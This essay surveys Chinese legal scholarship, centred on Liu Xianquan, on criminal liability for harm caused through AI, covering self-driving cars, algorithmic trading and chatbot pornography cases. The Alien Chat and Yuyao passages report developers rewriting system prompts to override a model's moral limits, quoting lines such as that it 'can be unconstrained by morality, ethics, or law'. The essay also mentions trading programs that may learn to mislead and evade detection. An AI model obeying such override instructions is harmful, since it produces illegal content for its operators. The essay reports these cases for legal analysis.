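# Liu Xianquan on the criminal liability of AI developers and users

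## Classifying the machine and the risk

Liu Xianquan is a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In 2018 and 2019 Liu published a scheme for deciding whom the criminal courts should punish when a product that runs on artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. The candidates are the developer, by which Liu means whoever designs or programs the product, the user, who operates it or uses it, and, in the future, the machine itself. The main text is an article in the first 2019 issue of the law journal *Faxue*, published in Japanese as Liu (2021), *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of artificial intelligence").

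Liu came to the subject from economic crime. Liu holds a doctorate from Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and Matsumiya Takaaki, the Ritsumeikan University professor who supervised the Japanese translation, describes Liu as China's leading researcher on economic criminal law. Liu (2026) continues this work in *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* ("Criminal regulation of trading that abuses technological advantage in the age of AI"), which proposes adding the abuse of "technological advantage" to the crime of manipulating securities and futures markets.

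The government partly prompted the work on AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a Development Plan for a New Generation of AI, which the news site Huanqiu summarised as three steps to bring the country to the world's leading level by 2030. The plan also called for AI laws, ethical norms and a capacity to assess and control safety. Liu quotes that passage in arguing that the law should give developers and users duties to prevent risk.

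Liu Renwen, in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal risks of intelligent agents and the attribution of liability"), describes an explosive growth in criminal law publications on the topic after the plan. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI"), complains of an academic bubble full of false problems. She argues that AI does not change the basic doctrines of law and only raises the question of how to apply them in new settings. It is fair to judge Liu Xianquan's scheme by this standard, and for machines that already exist, the scheme meets it better than one might expect.

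### The rules a court starts from

Chinese criminal law punishes only someone who could understand what an act meant and choose whether to do it. Liu bases the whole classification on who has this capacity to recognise and control.

A person with that capacity may still have committed no crime, because the Criminal Law also requires intent or negligence. A person acts with intent if they know that an act will harm society and either want the harm or let it happen. The second possibility matters for AI because a developer can accept that people will die without wanting anyone to. A person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if they foresaw it but too readily trusted that it would not happen. Negligence is a crime only where a provision makes it one. If the harm came from a cause that the person could neither foresee nor resist, it is an accident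 and there is no crime.

People commit a joint crime only if they act together and with intent. If a programmer and a driver are each careless, they are not partners in a crime, and the court judges each for their own negligence. An organisation such as a company can also be an offender where the law provides for it. The court then normally fines the organisation and punishes the people responsible. Liu recalls that the 1979 code left organisations out, an important reason being that its main penalties, such as death and imprisonment, could not be applied to them. Legislators adapted the penalties, and the 1997 code includes organisations. Liu draws on this history to argue that a machine could one day become an offender too.

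### Two questions, three stages

Liu divides machines into ordinary robots, weak AI and strong AI, or "yesterday", "today" and "tomorrow". Ordinary robots, such as cash machines and computer-controlled factory arms, are not capable of deep learning, which means training a many-layered network on data. Weak AI is capable of deep learning but does not decide and act under a consciousness and will of its own. Liu's examples are shopping recommendations, the programs that beat the world's Go champions, self-driving cars and systems that hold a conversation. Strong AI would also be capable of deep learning, but would decide and act under its own consciousness and will. Liu wrote in 2019 that no such machine had yet appeared. Liu illustrates strong AI with David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, but concedes that David is a fantasy.

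Liu bases this classification on the claim that as robots' capacity to recognise and control grows, human consciousness and will play a smaller part in the "act". Self-determination and free will are the core of criminal capacity, so if they pass from the person to the machine, liability must pass too. This has not happened with weak AI, because it recognises and controls only within a human program.

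In the 2026 article, Liu says trading software has a certain autonomy, meaning that it makes decisions using preset algorithms without human intervention. Under the 2019 test, such software is still weak AI at most. A trading program could run unattended for months and still be weak AI, so a court cannot infer strong AI from the absence of an operator.

Liu credits the term "strong AI" to the philosopher John Searle and attributes to him the view that a suitably programmed computer really thinks. Searle coined the term to attack that view. The error doesn't undermine a legal definition, since a lawyer can stipulate what a term means, but it hides how much philosophers disagree about whether a machine can think, which a court would have to decide.

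Liu also estimates how much of the machine is "human" at each stage, giving 10–30% for an ordinary robot, perhaps 50–70% for weak AI, and 90% or more for strong AI, possibly even over 100%. Liu does not define what these percentages count or offer a method for measuring them, and the ranges have gaps between them, so a machine at 40% or 80% belongs to no stage. The nearest thing to evidence is a footnote about a contest in August 2017, in which a system called "Alpha Doctor" recognised rectal cancer in MRI scans slightly more accurately and far faster than doctors from top-grade hospitals. That result shows skill, but strong AI differs from weak AI in having a will, which a machine could lack however well it reads scans.

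Liu bases a conclusion about liability on these numbers. The human share is larger in weak AI, and the developer's programming mostly determines it, so Liu concludes that developers and users should bear heavier liability for crimes involving weak AI than offenders bear for crimes involving ordinary robots. A figure nobody can check is weak support for that conclusion, and the two questions are enough to classify the machines without it.

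### The cash machine

The 2019 scheme builds on a position on cash machines that Liu took in a 2017 article on online property crime. Cash machines were an old problem for Chinese criminal lawyers. Fraud requires a victim who hands over property because of a false belief, and a machine does not seem to have beliefs. Liu cites Zhang Mingkai for the view that a cash machine is simply a machine, and Liu Mingxiang for the view that the law should treat it as a person.

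Liu thinks both views go too far. The designers gave the cash machine one function of the human brain, recognition, which it uses to compare the PIN someone types with the PIN the cardholder registered at the bank. It has no feelings, speech or judgement beyond that. It embodies the will of the people who programmed it, and an offender can deceive that will through the machine.

According to Liu, a lawful withdrawal requires a valid card, the correct PIN and a person entitled to use the card. The machine checks only the card and the PIN, so someone who has another person's card and PIN can exploit the missing check and receive money through a false recognition. Liu classes this as fraud, just as if the offender had fooled a bank clerk, and finds it entirely reasonable that the Criminal Law treats using another person's bank card as credit-card fraud.

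Liu classifies Xu Ting's case differently, as theft. In 2006 Xu, whose account held about 170 yuan, withdrew some 170,000 yuan from a malfunctioning cash machine. Xu was the cardholder and used a genuine card and the right PIN, so the machine identified the customer correctly, and Xu took advantage of a fault. Liu compares this to taking property from someone who is mentally ill, since the illness is not a false belief that the taker produced. The Guangzhou courts also convicted Xu of theft, imposing a life sentence at first and five years after a retrial in 2008.

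The distinction is clear in these two cases but would be less clear in others. Liu treats exploiting either a disordered program or a mechanical fault as theft. Suppose someone wears specially patterned glasses that cause a face-recognition terminal to misidentify them as the account holder. The misidentification points to fraud, but it relies on a weakness in the terminal's programming, which points to theft. Liu does not discuss such a case. Liu's reasoning probably favours fraud, because the offender caused the misidentification rather than just coming across a machine that was already broken.

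When an ordinary robot is the tool of a crime rather than its target, Liu holds only the user liable. The developer is not liable, just as the designer and maker of a kitchen knife are not liable when somebody kills with it.

The knife comparison covers only deliberate misuse. Liu Renwen mentions a technician at a Volkswagen plant in Germany who died after being seized by a robot and pressed against a metal plate in 2015. Liu Renwen counts the machine as a "smart robot", but Liu Xianquan gives a computer-controlled factory arm as an example of an ordinary one. If the Volkswagen robot was an ordinary robot, the comparison doesn't apply, because nobody was using it as a weapon. A court would have to apply the general rules about negligence and ask whether someone had built, programmed or operated the robot carelessly.

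### What kind of risk

Liu described the risks in different terms in 2018 and 2019. In early 2018, in the journal *Dongfang Faxue* (Oriental Law), Liu wrote of *neiyou* and *waihuan*, internal and external risks, after an old phrase for a state with troubles at home and enemies abroad. In the 2019 article, Liu does not use the phrase and defines a criminal risk as the possibility that a crime will occur, using "crime" in two senses. The first is conduct that the existing code already forbids and that people now commit in a new way, with AI. The task there is to divide liability under existing law. The second is seriously harmful conduct that is specific to the AI age and not yet covered by the code, so the legislature has to act first.

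It would be unwise to assume that "internal" and "external" mean the same in the 2019 pair as in the 2018 one, because both words can fit many distinctions. Cheng Xuejun, whom Liu cites in 2026, uses a similar-sounding pair for generative AI in the securities market, where regulation and market liquidity are the external risks and algorithms and internal operations are the internal ones. A court can use only the 2019 distinction, because it depends on whether a provision already covers the conduct.

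Liu Xianquan finds that the existing criminal code and judicial interpretations can deal with nearly all the threats weak AI poses to national and public security, personal information, the economic and social order, and life and property. Lending platforms that use AI to search out a debtor's relatives and friends may commit the crime of infringing personal information. Traders who use it to move prices fall under insider dealing or market manipulation. In April 2018 an unknown player won an amateur Go tournament in Lishui with the help of a Go program. Liu Xianquan would call such cheating fraud if the player did it for a large prize, and no crime if there was no large prize. His approach applies existing law to new facts, as Liu Yanhong asked.

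There are exceptions, even with weak AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Liu saw no law in China that could adequately regulate such accidents. Another example is a Moscow hotel that offered "robot prostitution" during the 2018 World Cup. Liu concludes that current provisions give no definite answer on whether doing the same in China would be the crime of organising prostitution. Treating it as that crime might be reasoning by analogy, which the principle of legality forbids in criminal law, but declining to do so would imply that the service does no serious harm to social order. So even when a machine is classified as weak AI, there may be no offence to charge.

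Liu Renwen classifies the risks by how the harm comes about. People may misuse AI as a tool, for instance by harvesting personal data for a fraud, or they may lose control of it, either through program error in weak AI or because strong AI acts independently, outside its program. The example of program error is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the driving system mistook the bright white side of a trailer for sky. Liu Renwen cites Liu Xianquan's other article of early 2018, in the journal *Fashang Yanjiu*, only for independent action, so the full division should count as Liu Renwen's. It still fits Liu Xianquan's scheme well, because a court can use it to identify the next question. Misuse raises the question of intent, and program error raises the question of whether anyone breached a duty of care. The machine's own liability could come up only in cases of independent action.

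### Generative AI in the same scheme

Liu kept the same stages after chatbots arrived. In *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* ("Criminal-law protection of citizens' privacy in the age of AI"), Liu (2025) still divides AI into ordinary, weak and strong, and puts generative AI in the weak stage. Ordinary AI may give rise to new privacy interests, such as the profile that a company builds from a user's behaviour. Generative AI can process large amounts of apparently harmless data until they identify a particular person. Strong AI might put in doubt whether privacy survives at all. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of criminal capacity") also classes ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI.

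The English abstract of the privacy article translates strong AI as "artificial general intelligence", which can mislead readers. That term usually describes a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and such a system need not have a will of its own. Without one, it would still be weak AI by the 2019 test, however capable it became, and any liability would stay with people.

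It is much less clear how anyone would recognize that a machine had crossed the line into strong AI. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("A theory of acting subjects for attributing liability in AI crime"), objects that theories that make AI criminally liable have trouble fixing the point at which they start to apply. Wu also rejects treating AI as a mere tool, since that does not fully address its autonomy. The objection about timing seems right for Liu's scheme. An expert witness can tell a court whether a product uses deep learning, but Liu describes no procedure for establishing that it has a will. A court that follows the scheme will therefore in practice have to presume that anything that learns is weak AI.

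## Deliberate misuse by developers and users

Liu treats weak AI as a tool, so only people can be liable. A court therefore looks first at what the developer and the user intended, and whoever deliberately commits a crime with the AI is liable. If both contributed to the harm, Liu divides liability between them according to what each knew and wanted.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the division, a company develops a bedside machine that learns a patient's needs and gives out medicine, and a nephew wants his rich uncle dead.

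### What each of them knew

If the developer and the nephew agree in advance that the machine will give the uncle an overdose, they have committed a joint crime, and both are guilty of intentional homicide. Liu discusses this case only briefly because the ordinary rules on joint crime cover it.

Suppose instead that the developer and the nephew never agreed on anything. The developer builds a machine that can only poison whoever is in the bed, and the nephew buys one knowing this. Liu holds each of them separately liable for an intentional crime. In practice this may be hard to distinguish from a conspiracy, since someone who sells a poisoning machine face to face hardly needs to discuss the plan. The distinction is clearer if the sale is anonymous.

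The developer might instead sell the poisoning machine to a nurse as an ordinary dispenser. The nurse believes the machine is lawful and so has no criminal intent. According to Liu, the nurse is liable for negligence if the nurse had a duty to foresee the harm. Otherwise, the death is a pure accident on the nurse's part. Liu does not explicitly address the developer's liability, but the developer intended a death, and the nurse's lack of intent is no defence for the developer.

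In another version, the developer makes a sound and lawful machine, and the nephew enters a false body weight so that it gives too much. Only the nephew is liable, for an intentional crime. If he had typed the wrong weight by mistake, the question would be whether he was negligent.

In the most complicated case, a careless developer's programming error makes the machine lose its record of earlier doses whenever someone restarts it. The nephew notices this and restarts it all night. Liu says that such a user may be an indirect perpetrator, and that the developer is guilty of a negligent crime. They share no intent, so they are not partners, and a court would convict them of different crimes for the same death.

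### Who is the intermediary?

An indirect perpetrator commits a crime through another person who is innocent or less culpable. Liu does not say who that person is when the nephew restarts the machine.

The machine can't easily be the intermediary, because Liu insists that weak AI is only a tool, and someone who kills with a tool is a direct perpetrator. The best reply on Liu's behalf is that an intermediary need not have criminal capacity. An adult who sends a small child to steal is a standard example of an indirect perpetrator. But the child acts, and Liu denies that weak AI acts independently. Treating the machine like the child would make it an independent actor, a status Liu reserves for strong AI.

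The developer is a more promising candidate, being a person less culpable than the nephew. A doctor who gives a nurse a poisoned syringe may act through the nurse even if the nurse was careless not to check it. But the doctor gets the nurse to act, whereas the developer had finished the program before the nephew had his idea. The nephew only takes advantage of a mistake the developer had already made.

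It would be simpler to call the nephew a direct perpetrator. He is guilty of an intentional crime either way, so the label probably makes little difference to him. The term "indirect perpetrator" would fit if he persuaded an unsuspecting nurse to restart the machine for him. It also fits the developer who sells the poisoning machine to a nurse as an ordinary dispenser, although Liu does not use the term there.

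### Heavier punishment

Liu argues that both developers and users should face heavier liability with weak AI because the machine's human-like abilities come from its developer. This is a fair reason to punish a developer more heavily for deliberately building a poisoning machine. A machine that learns when the nurses are away is more dangerous than one that runs on a timer, and the developer chose to make it so. But the same reason doesn't justify punishing the nephew more heavily. He did not give the machine its abilities, and his intent and the harm are the same as if he had tampered with an ordinary programmed pump.

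There may be other reasons to punish some users more heavily, such as the scale of the harm, since AI could allow one person to defraud thousands of people. But scale depends on what the user did rather than on the class of machine, and a court can take the scale of a fraud into account whatever tool the offender used.

A large number of outputs can also lead a court to overestimate how serious a crime is. *Legal Daily* (2026), in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* ("Developers jailed for 'training' an AI model to output obscene images for profit"), reported a case in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, in which a chatbot had generated more than 370,000 images. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should punish mass generation and wide distribution severely, but discount numbers that are high only because AI produces images in bulk with one click. His approach is more careful than a general rule that crimes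 with weak AI deserve more punishment.

### Finding an offence

Deliberate misuse can lead to a conviction only if an offence covers the conduct. Liu thinks existing offences cover most misuse of weak AI. For example, the crime of infringing personal information can apply to gangs that steal a website's user database and try the same passwords on other sites. Robo-advisers are programs that suggest investments to suit a customer's goals and appetite for risk. Liu does not count their use as market manipulation, because they do not disrupt normal trading.

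Cheating at Go is harder to classify under an existing offence when there is no large prize. Someone might compare it to cheating in an exam, but Liu replies that Go tests thinking and decision-making, while ordinary exams test memory and the use of particular knowledge. That difference seems irrelevant. A better reason, which Liu's own discussion suggests, is that the exam offences concern national examinations laid down by law, which a Go tournament is not. Liu's doubt about robot prostitution comes from the same worry about stretching an offence beyond its wording.

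### Proving intent in automated trading

In market cases, the offence exists but intent is hard to prove. Liu's 2026 article observes that traditional evidence, such as trading records and confessions, is of little help when a program makes its own decisions at high speed. Liu therefore proposes a two-step test.

Investigators first compare the suspicious trades with normal trading and look for anomalies, such as a trader repeatedly placing and canceling orders within a very short time. They then examine whether the program's strategy includes a module for disturbing the market, whether its settings go beyond what reasonable hedging requires, and whether people can intervene in its feedback system. If the anomaly matches the program's design, a court can infer intent even though the program made some of the decisions. Profit is not necessary, because Liu regards it as a motive and not as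 part of the intent.

The order is sensible, since funds treat their algorithms as trade secrets and investigators shouldn't inspect them without a reason. The test should work well on a program that contains, in Liu's example, a "misleading signal generator". It is less useful for a program that learns on its own to mislead. Liu warns that generative AI could keep inventing ways to evade detection, but such a program might contain no suspicious module.

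Suppose a trader notices that a trading program is behaving strangely but leaves it running for the profits. Under the general rule, knowingly letting harm happen counts as intent. But Liu says that manipulation requires a direct purpose of controlling or influencing the market. This trader may not have one, so Liu's test does not settle whether the trader is guilty.

Liu also considers which kinds of trading are criminal. In the Yishidun case, China's first criminal case about high-frequency trading, a company used its own untested system to gain a speed advantage and hid accounts from regulators. It placed and cancelled orders to create a false impression of the market, a practice known as spoofing. Article 182 of the Criminal Law, on market manipulation, did not list spoofing at the time, so the court convicted under a catch-all clause on "other methods". The legislature added spoofing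 to the list in 2020.

For techniques that are still not on the list, Liu would apply the catch-all clause only if the trader seriously violates the principles of openness, fairness and impartiality and also abuses a dominant position to control the market. Flooding an exchange with false orders to clog its system can meet both conditions, while placing small orders to test the market meets neither. Liu also sees no crime when several funds sell at once because their algorithms are similar. Their sales may distort prices, but each fund decides independently and none abuses a dominant position.

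Liu's proposed amendment would add "technological advantage" to the advantages of capital, holdings and information that Article 182 already names. Both conditions would still apply, so Liu does not intend the change to make more conduct criminal. It would make the article clearer for judges and align it more closely with the Securities Law, which already forbids automated trading that disrupts an exchange.

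### The Alien Chat case

A Shanghai case shows how courts have dealt with intent when the product is a chatbot. Alien Chat was an app that offered companionship from AI characters. Its developers connected it to an overseas language model and launched it in June 2023. Yicai reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that they did so without a security assessment or registration.

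The *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) reported the trial court's figures in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* ("Appeal verdict in 'China's first case of an AI service provider and pornography'"). About 116,000 people had registered, and about 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. The police examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 of the segments (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users.

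The police arrested two people in April 2024 after a user reported the app. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them of producing obscene articles for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided their appeal on 3 December 2026. Liu Siwei (2026), a reporter for the *Beijing News*, wrote in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* ("Appeal verdict in China's first case of AI developers jailed over pornography: charge adjusted, sentences unchanged") that the court changed the charge to producing and disseminating obscene articles for profit. It left the sentences unchanged, and the verdict is final.

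The authorities had disagreed about the charge. Liu Siwei reported that the police detained one defendant for producing obscene articles, the prosecutors indicted for disseminating them, and the trial court went back to the charge of producing them. An important reason was the court's finding that the defendants had written and modified system prompts to overcome the model's moral limits. System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The legal technology company HaystackID quotes one instruction that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and another that the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law".

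The defence said the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and meet users' emotional needs. It also argued that the foreign models were prone to explicit replies anyway, and asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts necessarily lead to pornography. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 over the need for expert evidence and sat again in May. Neither newspaper reported how it resolved the technical dispute.

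Liu Xianquan does not appear to have commented on the case, so applying the 2019 scheme to it goes beyond what Liu has written. The defendants developed the app, but they were also users of a model that someone else had built. If their prompts made a lawful model produce obscene text, they resemble the nephew who enters a false weight. If they took advantage of a model already prone to producing it, they resemble the nephew who exploits the restart error. Both nephews are guilty, so the defence's argument about the model helps only if the defendants did not know what it would do, and the wording of the prompts makes that hard to believe.

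The case also falls outside Liu's five situations, none of which covers a developer who deliberately builds a machine for both lawful and criminal use. Most of the sampled conversation was not obscene, so Alien Chat was not fit only for crime, but on the trial court's findings its developers did not intend it only for lawful use. A court would have to rely on Liu's more general rule that anyone who deliberately uses weak AI to commit a crime is liable for it.

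According to HaystackID, Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions why the law should punish "helpers" when the users face no charges. The objection is serious if the users produced the obscene text and the developers only helped. The lawyer Xu Hao points out that the model and the platform are public, even though the chats may seem private. That supports a charge of disseminating, though each reply went only to the user who asked for it.

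The Yuyao court's ruling answers Yan's objection. The six defendants there had also changed a model's system prompts, and had added a function for generating obscene images. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. According to *Legal Daily*, the court replied that users could act only within the framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants kept substantive control over the output. It sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

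Liu's premise that weak AI acts only within a human program leads to the same conclusion. This reasoning is more convincing for Yuyao, where more than 9,000 of 12,500 sampled still images were obscene, than for Alien Chat, where users' choices seem to have mattered more.

Other developers will build an ordinary chatbot and only later discover that customers are using it to commit crimes. Liu holds the user liable for misusing a lawful machine, but does not say what happens if the developer finds out and keeps providing the chatbot. Zeng and Wu, two Shanghai lawyers, discuss this in *Criminal compliance for AI-generated content*. They point to newer offences such as assisting online crime and failing to carry out information security duties, and warn that a court may presume that a provider knew about a crime even without an agreement with the user. China's interim rules on generative AI also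 require providers that find illegal content to stop it, remove it and report it.

The offence of assisting online crime requires the helper to know that others are using the network to commit crimes, as Shi explains in *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes*, so it fits Alien Chat poorly if the users committed none. Shi would place the main liability on a developer who knows that a technology may be used illegally but builds in no safeguard. This rule is too broad if knowing that misuse is possible is enough, because anyone who makes a general-purpose chatbot knows that someone may misuse it. Knowledge of actual misuse is a better test. If the company learns that relatives are killing patients by entering false weights and keeps selling the machine unchanged, it is arguably letting the deaths happen, which Chinese law counts as intent.

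## Negligence, foreseeability and pure accident

Under Liu's scheme, a court considers negligence if nobody intended harm. Liu requires a duty of care set by laws or regulations, a breach of that duty, and serious harm resulting from the breach, so writing careless code that hurts nobody is not a crime of negligence.

Liu gives the example of a law that expressly requires the designer of a self-driving car to make sure it follows traffic rules. If the car then breaks a rule and causes an accident, a court can hold the designer liable. In 2019, however, Liu found only April 2018 trial rules on road testing and some local documents.

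Liu wants the law to hold designers to a higher, professional duty of care, because AI is risky and highly specialised. Most users would owe only the ordinary care expected in daily life. Users in fields such as law, medicine and aerospace could also owe a professional duty if special requirements govern how they use the machine. A surgeon who ignores the rules for a surgical robot may be professionally negligent, while the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner could at most be ordinarily negligent.

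Liu borrows the definition of professional negligence from a Japanese textbook. Japan has a general offence of causing death through professional negligence, but China has only offences for specific cases, such as causing a medical accident. In China, the higher duty of care would therefore mainly affect how much care a court expects.

### A driverless taxi at a red light

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a temporary red light at roadworks and kills a worker because its programmers forgot about temporary lights. Liu holds the designer liable, provided the law had imposed the duty. The traditional traffic-accident crime applies to people engaged in transport, and Liu reasons that only the program is driving this taxi. In Liu's view, the passenger is not liable because they did nothing to cause the accident.

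Now suppose the passenger is in a hurry and breaks the operating rules by switching the taxi to a maintenance mode that ignores temporary lights. Liu exempts only passengers who do not interfere, so this passenger may be negligent. If the programmers also carelessly left that mode open to passengers, Liu would punish the passenger and the programmers separately, each for their own negligence.

In another version, the car has a driver's seat, and the person in it keeps watching a film after a takeover request from the system. Liu asks how the maker and the driver should share liability after such a request, but doesn't answer the question and says that the legislature must do so clearly.

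Finally, the car might miss the light because of a fault that no available test could have revealed. Liu calls this a pure accident and would punish nobody.

Negligence is harder to separate from pure accident than Liu suggests. Liu argues that even when a program malfunctions, the root cause is an error or negligence in designing and writing it, so the designer's liability seems beyond doubt. But people can make errors without being negligent. If the designer were guilty whenever a program malfunctioned, no malfunction could be a pure accident. The Criminal Law still requires a court to ask whether the designer should have foreseen the error.

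### Which crime could the maker commit?

Pi Yong (2022), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the criminal liability of producers of self-driving cars"), argues that existing offences hardly cover crashes involving these cars. The traffic-accident crime does not fit the producer, because making a car is not driving it. There is also a crime of producing goods that fail safety standards, but no such standards existed for fully driverless cars.

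Pi doubts that standards would solve the problem. High standards would delay the technology, while low ones would give makers a "licence to kill", since they could treat compensation as a business cost. Pi cites as precedent the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Ford calculated that a recall would cost more than compensating the victims. Meeting even a good standard shows only that a car was safe when it left the factory. A car that keeps learning on the road may learn to break the rules, much as Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up bad behaviour from users on its first day.

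Huang Chenchen (2020) notes in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* ("On the criminal liability of producers of defective AI products") that, on the prevailing view, a company cannot commit a negligent crime as an organisation. Prosecutors can still charge the individuals who organised, planned or carried out the harmful act. So the taxi's maker would not be guilty of forgetting the temporary light, but an engineer or manager might be. Liu writes of "the designer" as if this were one person, but hundreds of people may have worked on the program, and Liu's scheme offers no way to decide which of them would be liable.

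Pi goes too far in concluding that existing law can hardly hold the maker criminally liable. Wei Chao (2024) points out in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* ("Criminal liability for traffic accidents caused by autonomous vehicles") that if there were no traffic rules for driverless cars, a court could apply the crime of causing death by negligence instead. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* ("Criminal liability for traffic accidents in AI-assisted driving") also holds that makers may commit that crime, but not the crime of causing a traffic accident.

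Causing death by negligence normally carries three to seven years in prison, while the basic traffic-accident crime carries at most three. A programmer whose software missed a traffic light could therefore face a longer sentence than a driver who missed the same light. Where a driver was also negligent, the article on assisted driving would narrow the makers' liability by applying the traffic crime's thresholds of seriousness.

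Liu insists that the duty be found in laws or regulations. This suits the traffic-accident crime, which requires a breach of traffic rules, but it is too strict for the crime of causing death by negligence. The general definition of negligence depends on what a person should have foreseen, and programmers should foresee roadworks whether or not a regulation mentions them.

### What should the designer have foreseen?

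What a designer should foresee is harder to determine when a machine learns for itself than in the case of the forgotten traffic light. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* ("The direction of criminal attribution in the age of AI"), discusses a case from the German scholar Jan Joerden. In thick fog, a navigation device told a driver to turn right, and the car went into the Rhine. The driver and a passenger drowned. The maker of an ordinary device could have foreseen bad directions in fog and programmed against them. But if the device had learned and adapted beyond its original design, there might be nobody to blame. Chu would accept fewer negligence convictions to protect technical development and keep criminal law as a last resort.

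Wei Chao argues that an opaque algorithm does not excuse a car's maker, partly because the maker sets the program and experts can analyse it afterwards. This holds even though users may be unable to see how the car decides. Wei Chao also thinks full transparency is technically possible. That is too optimistic, since nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and work out everything it will do.

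Wei Chao has a better argument that doesn't depend on transparency. Someone who commits an intentional crime need not foresee exactly how the harm will come about, so it would be odd to demand more foresight of someone who is merely careless. It is enough that the maker breached a duty of care and created a risk the law does not allow. If opacity were a defence, makers would have a reason to build more complicated systems. But Wei Chao would acquit a maker who proves that its research and production met all the relevant standards, even if nobody can explain the crash.

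Pi objects to basing negligence on a general awareness that learning machines may get out of control. People feel such vague unease about almost any new technology, so the maker would in effect be liable whenever harm occurred. Zhou Guangquan (2026) looks for a middle position in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("Theory of negligence in the era of AI"). Zhou requires only a low degree of foresight of danger, which can be less definite than foresight of a particular accident but must be more than unease.

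Zhou focuses mainly on whether the designer could have avoided the harm. Designers must collect information about risks and plan how to exclude them, using measures that are reasonable and systematic for the technology of the time. Zhou also limits punishment by accepting that some risks are permissible and that people may rely on others to behave properly.

Under this test, the taxi's programmers are probably negligent, because roadworks are common and the program could have stopped the car at any signal it did not recognise. They need not have foreseen this particular worker or junction. Zhou's approach also seems the most practical for a court, which can examine test records and incident reports more easily than it can judge how uneasy a designer should have felt.

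Hindsight can still make a crash look more avoidable than it was. Wei Chao imagines a variation on the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which a driverless car kills a pedestrian whose white clothes match the bright sky. Wei Chao argues that the maker should have foreseen the problem because people wear clothes of every colour. Tesla improved its software soon after the real crash, and Wei Chao takes this to show that no technical barrier had stood in the way. But engineers can often fix a fault quickly once they know from an accident what to look for. The article on assisted driving handles this better. It would use the crash to identify the defect, but judge whether the maker could have foreseen it by the technology available beforehand.

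In Wei Chao's second case, the car mistakes a dark-skinned pedestrian for the road surface. Foreseeability is easier to establish here, because researchers had already found that such systems detected people with darker skin about 5% less often. Wei Chao would in principle keep cars with this bias off the road. If that proved impossible, the car should at least slow down and sound its horn when in doubt, and stop if it still could not tell what was ahead. A complete ban is more questionable, since a biased car might still kill fewer people of every skin colour than human drivers do. Wei Chao rightly replies to a similar argument that a particular death can still be a crime even if the accident rate is low, but this does not settle whether to ban the car.

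### Limits that the maker knows about

Pi, Huang, Wei Chao and Zhou would probably all agree with Liu about the fault that no test could have revealed. They would disagree if the maker knew of a weakness it could not fix, for example if the taxi's cameras worked poorly in low sun and no better cameras existed.

Liu's accident category covers harm from the limits of technical development and from causes that are hard to foresee. It is unclear whether this includes limits that were already known. Huang excuses only defects that current technology cannot detect, so a known limit would not qualify. Wei Chao distinguishes manufacturing defects, which remain despite all possible care, from design defects, which a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A car's bad cameras may be a permissible risk if the car meets production standards and no better design is available.

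Pi rejects this use of permissible risk because makers get most of the benefit while the public bears the danger. Pi argues that meeting a standard makes it lawful to produce the car but does not end the maker's responsibility for its safety on the road.

A maker that cannot improve the taxi's cameras can still stop it from driving into low sun. If the maker sells the taxi without any such restriction, the death does not look like a pure accident. Article 96 of China's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law takes a similar approach. According to an unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, it would require controls that prevent people from activating automated driving outside the conditions the maker designed it for.

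### After the sale

Liu's situations concern how people design and use a machine, but the maker of a connected car can keep changing it after the sale. Huang derives further duties from this control. A traditional carmaker can warn customers and recall cars, while the maker of an AI product can also disable a dangerous function from its server and send out a repair. Tesla sent out a repair after the 2016 crash.

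Suppose the undetectable fault kills someone on Monday. The maker finds the cause on Tuesday but leaves the taxis running, and another person dies on Friday. Huang would not punish the maker for the first death but would hold it liable for failing to prevent the second. This is a clear improvement on Liu's scheme, in which the designer's culpability lies in the design.

Huang also thinks makers must update their systems when technology improves, even if they know of no defect. That is too broad for criminal law. A maker could be liable for a death simply because a competitor had invented a better sensor.

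If the maker disables a function and warns the owners, an owner who hacks the car to restore that function bears the consequences. The maker is also not liable if a criminal hacks the car, unless the maker neglected to protect it.

Pi would go further and make the producer responsible for safety throughout the car's production and use. The producer would have to monitor its algorithms, prevent them from changing without authorisation, and step in remotely if a car was in serious danger or someone inside pressed an emergency button. Pi proposes making it a new crime to refuse to carry out these duties where the circumstances are serious. This would cover the company that leaves its taxis running on Friday.

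It may not cover the case of the forgotten traffic light, since a careless programmer has not refused to do anything. Pi would punish the maker in that case if the car failed a safety standard, but Pi and Huang both treat the product-standards crime as intentional. Pi's system therefore needs an ordinary negligence offence for honest mistakes in the code.

### The passenger who knows

Liu and Wei Chao both acquit the ordinary passenger, but for different reasons. Liu says the passenger contributed nothing to the accident. Wei Chao replies that the passenger helped to cause the death by starting the car and choosing where it went, but is excused because the passenger justifiably trusted the maker's promise that the car obeys the law.

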